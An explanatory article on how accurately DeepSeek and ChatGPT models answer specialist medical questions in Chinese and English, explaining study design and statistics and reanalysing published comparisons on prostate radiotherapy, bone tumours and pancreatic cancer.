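# DeepSeek and ChatGPT on specialist medical questions: how accurate they are, and whether the language matters

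## The two chatbots and how their medical answers are marked

DeepSeek and ChatGPT are chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary prose to questions people type. Each runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes its answers piece by piece. DeepSeek comes from a company of the same name in Hangzhou, China, which lets anyone download its models. ChatGPT comes from the American company OpenAI, which keeps the models behind it on its own servers.

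DeepSeek and ChatGPT are general-purpose chatbots, but since early 2025 doctors in many countries have asked them specialist medical questions and marked the replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, found 353 original articles on DeepSeek's medical uses from the first eleven months of 2025 and graded two thirds of them as low-quality evidence. Chinese institutions contributed the most papers, followed by Turkish ones, which probably explains why so many studies use questions in Chinese or Turkish as well as in English.

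### Which models the studies tested

"DeepSeek" and "ChatGPT" each refer to a series of models, and a score applies only to the model tested. The comparisons mostly test DeepSeek's V3 and R1 against OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, and later work adds models from the GPT-5 family. DeepSeek (2026) dates V3 to 26 December 2024 and R1 to 20 January 2025.

| Model | Maker | Released | How it answers | Position in December 2026 |
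|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | Directly | V4 has replaced it |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Reasons first | V4's "thinking" mode has replaced it |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Directly | Gone from ChatGPT |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) | Reasons first | Gone from ChatGPT |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | January 2025 | Reasons first | Gone from ChatGPT |
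| GPT-5 family | OpenAI | From August 2025 | Either way | Mostly gone from ChatGPT |

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but developers can still use it through the API, which lets their own programs call the model. It removed GPT-5.5 in October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a site that collects the company's announcements, and plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December.

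In their place, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Sol for paying users from 7 October and the lighter GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free and Go plans a day later. GPT-6.2 followed in November, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A version of Sol tuned for chat began to reach users about a week later, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026). The split between plans matters for medical studies because a team with a paid account may be testing a model that many patients never use.

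DeepSeek's current line is V4. V4-Pro has been on general release since August 2026. The newest model on the company's list is V4.1-Flash-1017, released on its website, app and API on 17 October (DeepSeek, 2026).

Most published comparisons tested versions that the makers have since replaced. This is true of every article that Zhang and colleagues collected, because their search stopped at 30 November 2025, before V4 or GPT-6 existed. Newer models do better on most general tests, so the old accuracy figures are probably too low for the current ones. It is harder to guess whether the gap between two languages has also narrowed. Since 24 November 2026, developers have also been able to have Astra and Sol search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, which no study from 2025 could have tested.

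The model behind a name can also change. In early 2025 developers reached V3 and R1 under the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner". By April 2026 both names led to V4-Flash, and DeepSeek had set a date in July for shutting them off. ChatGPT conversations begun with GPT-5.2 continued with GPT-5.5 after June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes update (2026-06-12)* (2026). Nobody can repeat an experiment from a paper that reports only "DeepSeek" or "ChatGPT", without a version or date.

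### Open weights and a proprietary service

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets, and anyone who has them can run the model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V3 and R1, so both are open-weight models. Jin, Tangsrivimol and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, call R1 open-source, as many writers do, but "open-weight" is more exact because DeepSeek has not released the training text. GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and the GPT-5 models behind ChatGPT are proprietary, so people can use them only through OpenAI's service or a partner's.

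Open weights let a user download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. A hospital can therefore keep its patients' data in-house. Franzen (2026), who covered the launch of V4.1-Flash for the news site VentureBeat, reports that the model comes under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. For research, the main benefit is that a downloaded model does not change. A team that keeps a copy of R1 can put the same question to it five years from now. Once OpenAI withdraws a proprietary model, nobody outside the company can do that.

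In practice, the size of the full models limits this freedom. R1 has 671 billion weights, though only about 37 billion are active for any one piece of text, as Jin and colleagues report. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, puts the download of V4-Pro at 893 gigabytes. Developers have also trained much smaller models, built on other companies' open models such as Llama, to imitate R1's output, a technique called distillation. Someone who runs "DeepSeek" on an ordinary computer is probably running one of these, and its medical scores may not match those of the full model. On DeepSeek's own website, the company chooses the version, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, so being able to download the weights makes no difference to the user.

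### What a reasoning model does differently

V3 and GPT-4o answer straight away. A reasoning model such as R1 or o1 first writes out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, and bases its answer on them. For example, if asked whether a patient on a blood thinner can have a biopsy, it might consider which drug the patient takes, how long the effect lasts and how much bleeding the procedure causes before giving advice.

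Jin and colleagues describe how DeepSeek made R1 from V3. The company first trained the model on a small set of high-quality worked examples to give it a readable style of reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a set of rules rewards attempts that reach the right result in the right layout, and training adjusts the model's weights to make such attempts more likely. DeepSeek's variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same question several times and credits each attempt by how far it beats the group's average. The company next trained the model on good outputs it had collected, about 600,000 samples of reasoning and 200,000 of other writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. A sister model, R1-Zero, was trained without the worked examples, and its reasoning was hard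 to read and mixed languages.

The rules rewarded mainly correct mathematics and working code, so it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to medicine. Reasoning should help when the answer follows from facts the model can already produce, such as a diagnosis from a list of findings, but it cannot supply a missing fact, such as the dose in one country's guideline. R1's advantage over V3 should therefore be larger on examination cases than on the questions in a patient leaflet.

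The newest products have blurred the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-5 launched with a router that determines whether a question needs slower reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 has thinking and non-thinking modes. In studies of these models, the mode matters as much as the version number.

### How a comparison study runs

A hospital team might want to know whether DeepSeek or ChatGPT gives better advice about kidney stones, and whether asking in Spanish or English makes a difference.

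The team first chooses its questions, say thirty, from a professional guideline, a health website's list of frequent questions, an examination bank or notes of what patients ask in clinic. Much of the result depends on this choice. Questions from a published list tend to have tidy answers that appear in many places on the web, so both chatbots will probably do well on them. Real patients ask messier questions and leave out much of their medical history.

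A bilingual doctor then translates the thirty questions. In a careful study, a second person translates them back into English without seeing the originals, and the team compares the two versions to catch shifts in meaning.

Someone now enters each question in a fresh chat, because a chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the same conversation. For the same reason, the team switches off any memory of past chats. It also records whether web search was on. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring a somewhat different answer when asked again. Asking each question three times takes little extra work and gives some idea of how much the answers vary, which a single answer can't show.

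Before the marking, the team hides which model wrote each answer by removing names, standardising the layout, deleting the reasoning that R1 displays above its answer, and shuffling the order. A doctor who uses ChatGPT every day may well still recognise its style. Graders can also see which language an answer is in. Translating all the answers into one language first would hide this but reintroduce translation errors, so comparisons between languages are nearly always less blind than comparisons between chatbots.

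Two or three specialists then independently score the 120 answers (thirty questions, two languages, two chatbots). The team averages their scores or settles disagreements by discussion, then runs a statistical test to estimate how likely a difference as large as the one it found would be by chance alone.

### An answer key or a panel of experts

Studies built on multiple-choice questions need no panel, because the examining body has published a key that shows whether each reply is right. Marking is quick and consistent, so a team can run hundreds of questions and compare the result with the pass mark or with human candidates' scores. But blind guessing among five options scores 20%, and unlike a patient's question, the test includes the correct answer. Questions that have been on the web for years may also be in the training text, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Above all, marking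 against a key cannot detect errors of omission, where an answer leaves out something the patient needs, because the model only picks a letter.

In expert-graded tests, clinicians score free-text answers, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. A grader can notice a missing warning, an outdated recommendation or a tone that would frighten a patient. But the score also depends on the grader. Specialists disagree about what counts as complete, some mark more harshly than others, and a long, fluent reply may impress them more than it should. Because marking takes time, such studies often use only a few dozen questions. Good models also tend to get nearly full marks, and when nearly every answer scores 4 or 5 out of 5, the scores no longer show which model is better (a ceiling effect).

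Roughly speaking, marking against an answer key can show whether a model picks the accepted answer, while marking by a panel of doctors can show whether they approve of what it writes.

### What the scores and tests mean

Free-text studies usually mark answers on a Likert scale, a short ordered rating scale, here from 1 for a poor answer to 5 for one that is fully accurate and complete. If the question is how to avoid another kidney stone, an answer that recommends two and a half to three litres of fluid a day, but does not mention that people with heart failure may have to drink less, might get a 4. One that tells the patient to give up calcium-rich food, which is common but mistaken advice, might get a 2. The scores only rank the answers. Averaging them treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown to be true.

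For that reason many teams compare two chatbots with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that compares the two answers to each question and works on the ranks of the differences. Suppose five graders score both chatbots on five questions. Chatbot A's average score is higher by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 points on four of them, and chatbot B's is higher by 0.8 on the fifth. The differences are ranked by size, regardless of which chatbot led, from 1 (the 0.2) to 5 (the 1.0), so B's lead gets rank 4. A's ranks add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11, and B's to 4. If the two chatbots were equally good, each sum would average 7.5, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 44% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a difference statistically significant only if it is below 5%.

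This test can miss real differences in small studies. Even if A had won all five questions, the p-value would be 6.25%, above the usual 5% cutoff, so five questions are too few to show a significant difference. The usual form of the test also discards ties. If both chatbots score 5 on twenty-five of thirty questions, the result depends only on the other five. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is weak evidence that the chatbots are equally good.

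Answers marked right or wrong need a similar calculation. Suppose A gets 90 of 100 examination questions right and B gets 85, with 82 that both get right. The comparison depends on the eleven questions that only one of them gets right, and A gets eight of those and B gets three. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so a five-point lead on 100 questions is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

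Rater agreement is how closely independent graders give the same answer the same score. Counting matches overstates it, because two graders who both pass almost everything will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two doctors sort ten answers into acceptable and unacceptable and agree on eight. If each accepted five, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which most readers would call moderate. If each accepted nine but rejected a different one, they still agree on eight, but chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero. Kappa can therefore be low in a study where most answers are good and the doctors agree on most of them.

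For scales with several steps, teams often use a weighted kappa, which treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5, or an intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. The two members of Zhang and colleagues' team who screened papers for the review reached a kappa of 0.93, which is high agreement. But deciding whether a paper fits a list of criteria is much easier than judging whether medical advice is complete, so panels of specialists are unlikely to come near that figure.

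### Why the language might change the answer

A language effect is a difference in the quality of one model's answers when the same question is asked in different languages. Researchers offer three reasons for it.

One possible explanation is the mix of languages in the training text. A model trained on far more medical writing in English than in Turkish has had more chances to learn the right facts and phrases in English. Similarly, a Chinese company's model may have been trained on more or better Chinese medical text than an American company's. This is plausible but hard to check because neither company publishes a full breakdown of its training text by language.

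Translation can also cause a gap in accuracy between languages. British doctors say "radical radiotherapy" for treatment that aims at a cure, but a literal translation may read more like "drastic radiotherapy" in another language, and the model then answers a slightly different question. A gap caused this way should disappear once a native-speaking specialist rewrites the question in that language.

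The last possible cause is that guidelines differ between countries. Chinese doctors routinely vaccinate newborns against tuberculosis and American doctors do not, so the correct answer for a parent depends on where they live. A model that follows American guidance will lose marks with a Chinese grader, or against a Chinese examination key, even if its Chinese is perfect. A study can test for this by naming the country or the guideline in the question. If the gap between languages closes, the model had the right information but applied the wrong country's rules. If the gap remains, the training text or the translation becomes the more likely cause.

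## Prostate cancer radiotherapy questions in Chinese and English

In radiotherapy for prostate cancer, doctors either beam radiation at the prostate from outside the body or place radioactive sources inside it. For some groups of patients it works about as well as surgery, so a man with prostate cancer may have to weigh the two. The side effects and follow-up are a lot to cover in one appointment.

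Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek vs ChatGPT*, asked both chatbots questions about prostate cancer radiotherapy in Chinese and in English. The researchers work at hospitals in Fujian, Sichuan and Zhejiang, China, mostly in urology, and describe their study as the first to test DeepSeek on prostate radiotherapy. DeepSeek's answers scored much higher than ChatGPT's in Chinese, and ChatGPT's scored slightly higher in English. Recalculation supports the Chinese result. The English difference is small enough to be chance, and the abstract reports part of it the wrong way round.

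### How the study worked

The team tested the March 2025 versions of DeepSeek R1 and ChatGPT-4o. Only R1 is a reasoning model, so the study compares two kinds of model as well as two makers. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, were already available and would have been a closer match.

The questions came from clinical guidelines and from what patients ask in clinic. The team removed any that were repetitive, unclear or too subjective, so the set is clearer and less subjective than what patients type. Of the 33 questions left, 13 covered foundational knowledge, 9 patient education, and 11 treatment and follow-up.

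Each question was then entered in a new chat, once per language and chatbot, giving 132 answers. A standard introduction before each question told the chatbot that a clinical consultation for a prostate cancer patient was under way, so a patient who types only the question at home might get a different reply. The example introduction in the paper names no country or guideline, and the authors do not describe how they translated the questions or whether anyone checked the translation.

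Five specialists in prostate radiotherapy, one junior, two mid-level and two senior, marked the answers independently without knowing which chatbot had written them. They used a five-point Likert scale:

- 5 for an answer that covers everything relevant, correctly, and that a reader could rely on completely
- 4 for one that is mostly correct, covers most of the main points and would do for most purposes
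- 3 for one that is just about adequate but needs work
- 2 for one with some faults in accuracy or coverage that someone would have to fix
- 1 for one full of mistakes and gaps

The panel discussed any answers they had scored differently. A senior clinician with more than ten years' experience of prostate cancer then made a final assessment of every answer. The published tables give one score per answer, and it is unclear how often the senior clinician changed the score the panel had agreed on.

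The scale combines accuracy and completeness in a single score. An answer can get a 3 because it is correct but incomplete, or because it is thorough but contains a mistake, and the difference would matter to a patient.

### Each chatbot did better in its maker's language

| Rating | DeepSeek, Chinese | ChatGPT, Chinese | DeepSeek, English | ChatGPT, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 18 | 22 |
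| 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.64 | 4.03 | 4.33 | 4.58 |

In Chinese, DeepSeek got the top rating on 25 of the 33 questions (76%) and ChatGPT on 12 (36%). In English, ChatGPT got it on 22 (67%) and DeepSeek on 18 (55%). Only the Chinese difference is statistically significant; Luo and colleagues report p < 0.001 for Chinese and p = 0.236 for English.

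The averages in the last row, which are not in the paper, make the differences look smaller. DeepSeek's lead in Chinese is about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale. If 4 is a passing score, DeepSeek passes on 29 questions and ChatGPT on 24. Across both languages, 110 of the 132 answers scored 4 or 5 and only three scored as low as 2, so the differences are mostly between good and very good answers.

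ChatGPT's average rose by 0.55 from Chinese to English, while DeepSeek's fell by 0.30. The reversal therefore came more from ChatGPT's weaker answers in Chinese than from DeepSeek's drop in English.

### The abstract swaps two figures

Luo and colleagues also broke the results down by type of question. This table gives the number of top ratings for each type, with the p-values they calculated for the difference between the chatbots.

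| Question group | Questions | DeepSeek, Chinese | ChatGPT, Chinese | p-value | DeepSeek, English | ChatGPT, English | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational knowledge | 13 | 10 | 5 | 0.047 | 4 | 9 | 0.047 |
| Patient education | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.375 | 8 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Treatment and follow-up | 11 | 9 | 4 | 0.031 | 6 | 7 | 0.563 |
| Sum of the groups | 33 | 25 | 12 | | 18 | 21 | |
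| Published total | 33 | 25 | 12 | <0.001 | 18 | 22 | 0.236 |

According to the abstract, DeepSeek received top ratings on nine of the English foundational questions (69.23%) and ChatGPT on four (30.77%). But the paper's table of English ratings shows four for DeepSeek and nine for ChatGPT.

The correct figure is 4, not the abstract's 9, because DeepSeek's published English total is 18 and the other two groups contribute 8 and 6. With 9, the total would be 23. The results text repeats the abstract's error and also says that 38.46% of DeepSeek's answers in the same group were rated 4, so the two ratings would add up to more than 107% of the answers. Somebody seems to have swapped the two chatbots' top ratings in the write-up but not their other ratings.

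One of ChatGPT's English answers counts as a 3 in the table of groups and as a 5 in the overall table. The groups contain 21 answers with a 5 (9 + 5 + 7) and four with a 3, while the overall table has 22 with a 5 and three with a 3. This changes ChatGPT's average by 0.06 and does not affect the main comparison.

The swapped figures affect what readers take from the paper. Luo and colleagues conclude that in English DeepSeek was better on foundational knowledge and patient education, and ChatGPT slightly better on treatment, but in their own table DeepSeek led only on patient education. Anyone who reads only the abstract, as many doctors will, would think DeepSeek was better on foundational knowledge in both languages. The journal accepted the paper fifteen days after receiving it, which may partly explain why nobody caught the error.

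In the corrected groups, the language pattern was strongest for foundational knowledge. When the questions were in English instead of Chinese, DeepSeek's top ratings fell from ten to four, while ChatGPT's rose from five to nine. The changes for treatment and follow-up were in the same directions but smaller. On patient education, however, both chatbots got two more top ratings in English than in Chinese.

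### Eight tests on 33 questions

For each language, the table gives one overall p-value and one for each of three groups. Four of the eight are below 0.05. Running that many tests raises the chance that some will look significant by luck, because each has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how quickly the risk of a false alarm grows when several models answer the same questions. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. In a simulation with related tests, which is more realistic, it was 19%. The same formula gives 34% for eight tests. The true figure for Luo and colleagues is probably lower, because their overall results include the same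 questions as the group results, but it is still well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For eight tests the cutoff becomes 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. Only the overall Chinese result is below it, since the three group results are at 0.031 and 0.047. The Holm correction, which is a little more lenient, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 8, the next with 0.05 / 7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. Here it stops at the second, because 0.031 is larger than 0.0071, so the outcome is the same.

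Differences between models often stop being significant after correction for multiple tests. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions, five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction, but only three did afterwards. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for such comparisons, reanalyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not significant after correction. Luo and colleagues used 33 questions and did not correct for multiple tests.

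Splitting 33 questions into three groups also leaves very few to compare in each. The p-value of 0.125 for English patient education is possible only if the chatbots tied on five of the nine questions and DeepSeek did better on the other four. With four untied questions, 0.125 is the lowest p-value possible (2 × (1/2)⁴), so the result could not have reached 0.05. The p-value of 0.031 for Chinese treatment questions means that the chatbots differed on six questions and DeepSeek did better on all of them. If ChatGPT had done better on one of the six, the p-value would have been above 0.05.

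The overall English result has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The chatbots tied on 13 questions, and one of them would have had to win at least 15 of the other 20 for a simple count of wins to be significant even at the 0.05 level. ChatGPT could therefore be somewhat better than DeepSeek at answering these questions in English without the study being able to show it.

The authors also did not test whether each chatbot's English answers differed from its Chinese ones. All eight tests compare DeepSeek with ChatGPT within one language. The published totals are not enough to run the missing test. ChatGPT's rise from 12 top ratings to 22 would have a p-value of about 0.002 if ten questions improved and none got worse, but about 0.11 if 21 improved and 11 got worse, and the tables are consistent with both. For DeepSeek's fall from 25 to 18, the p-value could range from 0.016 to 0.21.

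### Checking the Chinese result by hand

A sign test can check the overall Chinese result, though it counts only which chatbot scored higher on each question, not by how much. But it does pair the answers by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, so differences in question difficulty add less noise to the comparison.

Luo and colleagues report that DeepSeek scored higher on 16 of the 33 questions and tied with ChatGPT on 15, which leaves 2 on which ChatGPT scored higher. The test excludes the ties and calculates how likely a 16 to 2 split would be if each chatbot were equally likely to score higher on each of the other 18 questions.

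Eighteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways. ChatGPT wins none of them in 1 way, exactly one in 18 ways and exactly two in 153 ways, so a result this good for DeepSeek happens in 172 ways. A result equally good for ChatGPT would be just as surprising, so the test doubles the count:

p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153) / 262,144 ≈ 0.0013

This is below 0.00625, so the Chinese result survives the correction for eight tests even with a cruder test than the paper used. The paper lists three tests in its methods without specifying which produced which number, but the published figures match the signed-rank test. A split of 7 to 1 on foundational knowledge, 3 to 1 on patient education and 6 to 0 on treatment fits the Chinese ratings, adds up to 16 to 2 and reproduces all three group p-values. It also gives an overall signed-rank p-value of about 0.0006, in line with the "<0.001" in the paper, so the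 Chinese results, at least, are internally consistent.

If one question had gone to ChatGPT instead of DeepSeek, the split would have been 15 to 3 and the p-value 0.0075, just over the corrected cutoff. With three such changes, the p-value would be 0.096. The team collected only one answer to each question, and a few changes in either direction are quite possible on a second run.

A low p-value also doesn't show that the marks were fair. If the panel slightly preferred how R1 lays out its answers, that preference would affect the marks on question after question and lower the p-value.

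### How far to trust the marking

Five specialists marked the answers independently before comparing notes, whereas a study like this usually has two or three. But Luo and colleagues publish only the scores after discussion and senior review, with no measure of rater agreement, so it is unclear whether the panel mostly agreed from the start or the senior members persuaded the others. This matters because specialists can differ a good deal over such answers, as the marking of anaesthesia questions has shown, and because DeepSeek's lead in Chinese is only about 0.6 of a point.

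The same panel marked all 132 answers, so both languages were held to one standard. However, the panel's doctors worked at Chinese hospitals and were probably reading the English answers in a second language, in which they may be slower to notice an awkward phrase or a slightly wrong term. If so, the English scores would be a little too generous and too close together, which could hide a difference between the chatbots. The paper also does not describe the order of marking. A specialist who had just read two Chinese answers to a question would have a fuller idea of what a complete answer contains when marking the English ones.

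The blinding is also hard to judge because the paper does not report whether the team removed R1's displayed reasoning or standardised the layout.

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) provides CHART, a checklist for papers of this kind. Huo and colleagues drew it up after consulting 531 people, including doctors, journal editors and patients. It probably came too late for Luo and colleagues to use, but their paper meets its standards better than many do. They report the model names, the month of testing, the use of separate chats, the make-up of the panel and the blinding. In an earlier review of 137 such studies, fewer than 40% gave basic details such as the date of the queries.

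Luo and colleagues omit several items on the checklist, though. They do not explain why they chose 33 questions, test whether a chatbot gives the same answer twice, or report separately on answers that could mislead or harm a patient. They also do not print the answers, which is the most serious omission because it prevents other specialists from marking them again.

The study also covers one treatment for one cancer. Other teams have run similar comparisons on bone tumours and pancreatic cancer.

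### The explanation the study did not test

Luo and colleagues think DeepSeek did better in Chinese because of its training on Chinese medical text and its "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some parts of the model for any one piece of text. They attribute ChatGPT's English results to the large amount of English text it was trained on. They add that English medical terms are more standardised, and that Chinese questions can involve abbreviations and ideas from traditional Chinese medicine that a general model handles badly.

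The training-text explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The mixture-of-experts design is a weaker explanation. R1 has the same design in both languages, so the design alone cannot explain why its lead disappears in English. The same is true of R1's reasoning, which the study also offers as an explanation. Reasoning might have raised DeepSeek's scores in general, and a comparison with o1 would have helped to show by how much.

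DeepSeek got six top ratings out of nine on Chinese patient education, which they also take as a sign that it adapts content well to the local culture. But it got eight out of nine on the same questions in English, and its lead over ChatGPT on the Chinese ones was not significant.

Translation and differences between national guidelines could also have produced the reversal, and the study did not check for either.

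ChatGPT's advantage in English on the prostate questions did not extend to heart disease, where a comparison of the same two models found DeepSeek more accurate in both languages. *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports accuracy on a scale from 1 to 6 for questions about arteries narrowed by fatty deposits. DeepSeek R1 averaged 5.88 in English and 5.80 in Chinese, and ChatGPT-4o averaged 5.40 and 5.20. Both models did slightly better in English.

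Newer models showed a much larger language effect in another test on radiotherapy. In *Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question set*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used 1,053 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exercise book for people who plan and deliver radiotherapy. They asked four models the questions in Chinese, then in a machine translation into English that a senior physicist had reviewed.

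| Model | Correct in Chinese | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 99.8% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 98.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 62.6% |

V4-Pro's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 43 points in Chinese to 14 in English. In Chinese, all the differences between models remained significant after a Holm correction, which is much easier to achieve with 1,053 questions than with 33. Zhu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about the models' training text from the drop.

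DeepSeek's models may have learned these questions, or text very close to them, in Chinese. The book is on public sale with its answers printed in it, and the models got almost everything right in Chinese but missed between a quarter and a third of the same questions in English. The English questions may also have led them to apply another country's rules. Neither explanation would mean that DeepSeek understands Chinese patients better in general. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues' explanation would predict for an American model.

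## Bone tumours, pancreatic cancer and PET/CT scans

DeepSeek can outperform ChatGPT in English as well as in Chinese. On examination questions about bone and soft tissue tumours, asked in English, DeepSeek R1 got 74.7% right and GPT-4o 55.4%. In a pancreatic cancer study, R1 had little lead over OpenAI's o1, which is also a reasoning model. In a study of PET/CT scans, R1 and the much newer GPT-5.3 both answered nearly all the patients' questions well, but each put the right diagnosis first in only one of ten difficult cases.

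| | Bone and soft tissue tumours | Pancreatic cancer | PET/CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | R1, GPT-4o | R1, o1 | R1, GPT-5.3 Instant |
| Language | English, from a Chinese examination | English | English, with reports translated from Chinese |
| Questions | 249 examination questions, 1 case | 20 written from an American guideline | 39 patient tasks, 10 difficult cases |
| Marking | Answer key; 9 clinicians for the case | 2 surgeons, plus 2 doctors for the reasoning | 2 nuclear medicine specialists |

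### Bone and soft tissue tumours

Bone and soft tissue tumours are rare and hard to tell apart, with more than 100 types of sarcoma alone. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took the questions for *A comparative study on DeepSeek and ChatGPT for bone and soft tissue tumour practice* from the Chinese qualifying examination for senior specialists. They asked them on 3 and 4 February 2025, each in a new chat with web search on. Experts agreed on the answer key, following the World Health Organization's classification and Chinese guidelines. The paper does not describe how the questions were translated.

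| Topic | Questions | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical features and diagnosis | 58 | 75.9% | 70.7% | 0.675 |
| Laboratory tests and imaging | 46 | 76.1% | 56.5% | 0.077 |
| Pathology and genetics | 40 | 72.5% | 40.0% | 0.006 |
| Staging and prognosis | 25 | 84.0% | 56.0% | 0.062 |
| Treatment | 80 | 71.3% | 51.2% | 0.015 |
| All | 249 | 74.7% | 55.4% | <0.001 |

DeepSeek led on every topic, with its largest lead in pathology, the study of tissue samples. The abstract describes DeepSeek as significantly better in pathology and treatment. But Yang and colleagues had lowered their significance cutoff to 0.005 to allow for ten comparisons, and neither p-value is below it. The 20-point gap in treatment is also barely wider than the overall gap.

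Both models did much worse on questions with several right answers. DeepSeek scored 86.9% and ChatGPT 64.9% on the 191 questions with a single right answer, but they scored 34.5% and 24.1% on the 58 with several. A doctor planning treatment usually needs several things to be right at once, so the lower scores may be more relevant.

Yang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's lead to a design "optimized for medical reasoning" and training on oncology literature. This does not match what DeepSeek has published about R1, a general-purpose model. The paper also gives R1 280 billion weights, less than half the actual number. A simpler explanation for the lead is that R1 was the only reasoning model tested. Yang and colleagues passed over o1 partly because of its "preview status", although OpenAI had released the full version two months earlier.

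Nine senior clinicians also scored each chatbot's analysis of one patient with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects children and young adults. DeepSeek averaged 54.1 points out of 70 and ChatGPT 51.6 (p = 0.022). Because the comparison used a single case and one answer from each chatbot, the p-value shows only that these nine readers preferred DeepSeek's answer to ChatGPT's. ChatGPT could have scored higher on another case, or on a second run of the same one.

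### When both chatbots are wrong

A doctor who doubts DeepSeek's answer might ask ChatGPT the same question and feel reassured if the two agree. Yang and colleagues' bone tumour results give some idea of how reliable that check is. Only DeepSeek was right on 60 questions, only ChatGPT on 12 and neither on 51 (20.5%), which leaves 126 that both got right.

| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Total |
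|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek right | 126 | 60 | 186 |
| DeepSeek wrong | 12 | 51 | 63 |
| Total | 138 | 111 | 249 |

The paper's test of the overall difference treats the chatbots as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test on the 72 questions that only one of them got right makes DeepSeek's lead even clearer. DeepSeek got 60 of these right and ChatGPT 12, and if the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a hundred million times.

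ChatGPT is less useful for checking DeepSeek, though. Of the 63 questions DeepSeek got wrong, ChatGPT also got 51 wrong (81%) and had the right answer to only 12. Using DeepSeek to check ChatGPT works better, because DeepSeek was right on 60 of the 111 questions ChatGPT got wrong. Even then, the user sees two different answers and has to work out which to believe.

The two chatbots had 51 errors in common, but would have shared only about 28 (63 × 111 / 249) if their errors were unrelated. Part of the excess comes from questions with several right answers, which both chatbots often got wrong. DeepSeek missed only 25 single-answer questions, so at least 26 of the shared errors must be on questions with several right answers. Calculating the expected overlap separately for each format raises it to about 38, still well below 51. The rest of the excess probably reflects gaps that the models have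 in common, such as the classification of rare tumour types, which Yang and colleagues mention.

The reported results do not include how often both chatbots gave the same wrong answer. If they did so every time both were wrong, they would have agreed on 177 questions and been right on 126 of those, or 71%, which is slightly worse than DeepSeek alone. If they never did, every answer they agreed on would have been right. The accuracy of shared answers must lie between 71% and 100%, and this evidence does not justify treating agreement between two chatbots as confirmation.

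### Pancreatic cancer

Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Punching Above Its Weight*, compared R1 with o1, which the bone tumour study had avoided doing. They wrote 20 questions from the pancreatic cancer guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and put them to the models on 13 February 2025. Before each question, they instructed the model to answer briefly, as a pancreatic cancer specialist, in line with the current NCCN guideline. This specified which country's rules to apply, which removes one problem of the prostate radiotherapy study.

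Two pancreatic surgeons scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Two other doctors, with expertise in generative AI, scored the reasoning each model displayed. The table gives the median scores.

| | R1 | o1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 | 0.527 |
| Comprehensiveness | 5 | 4.5 | 0.015 |
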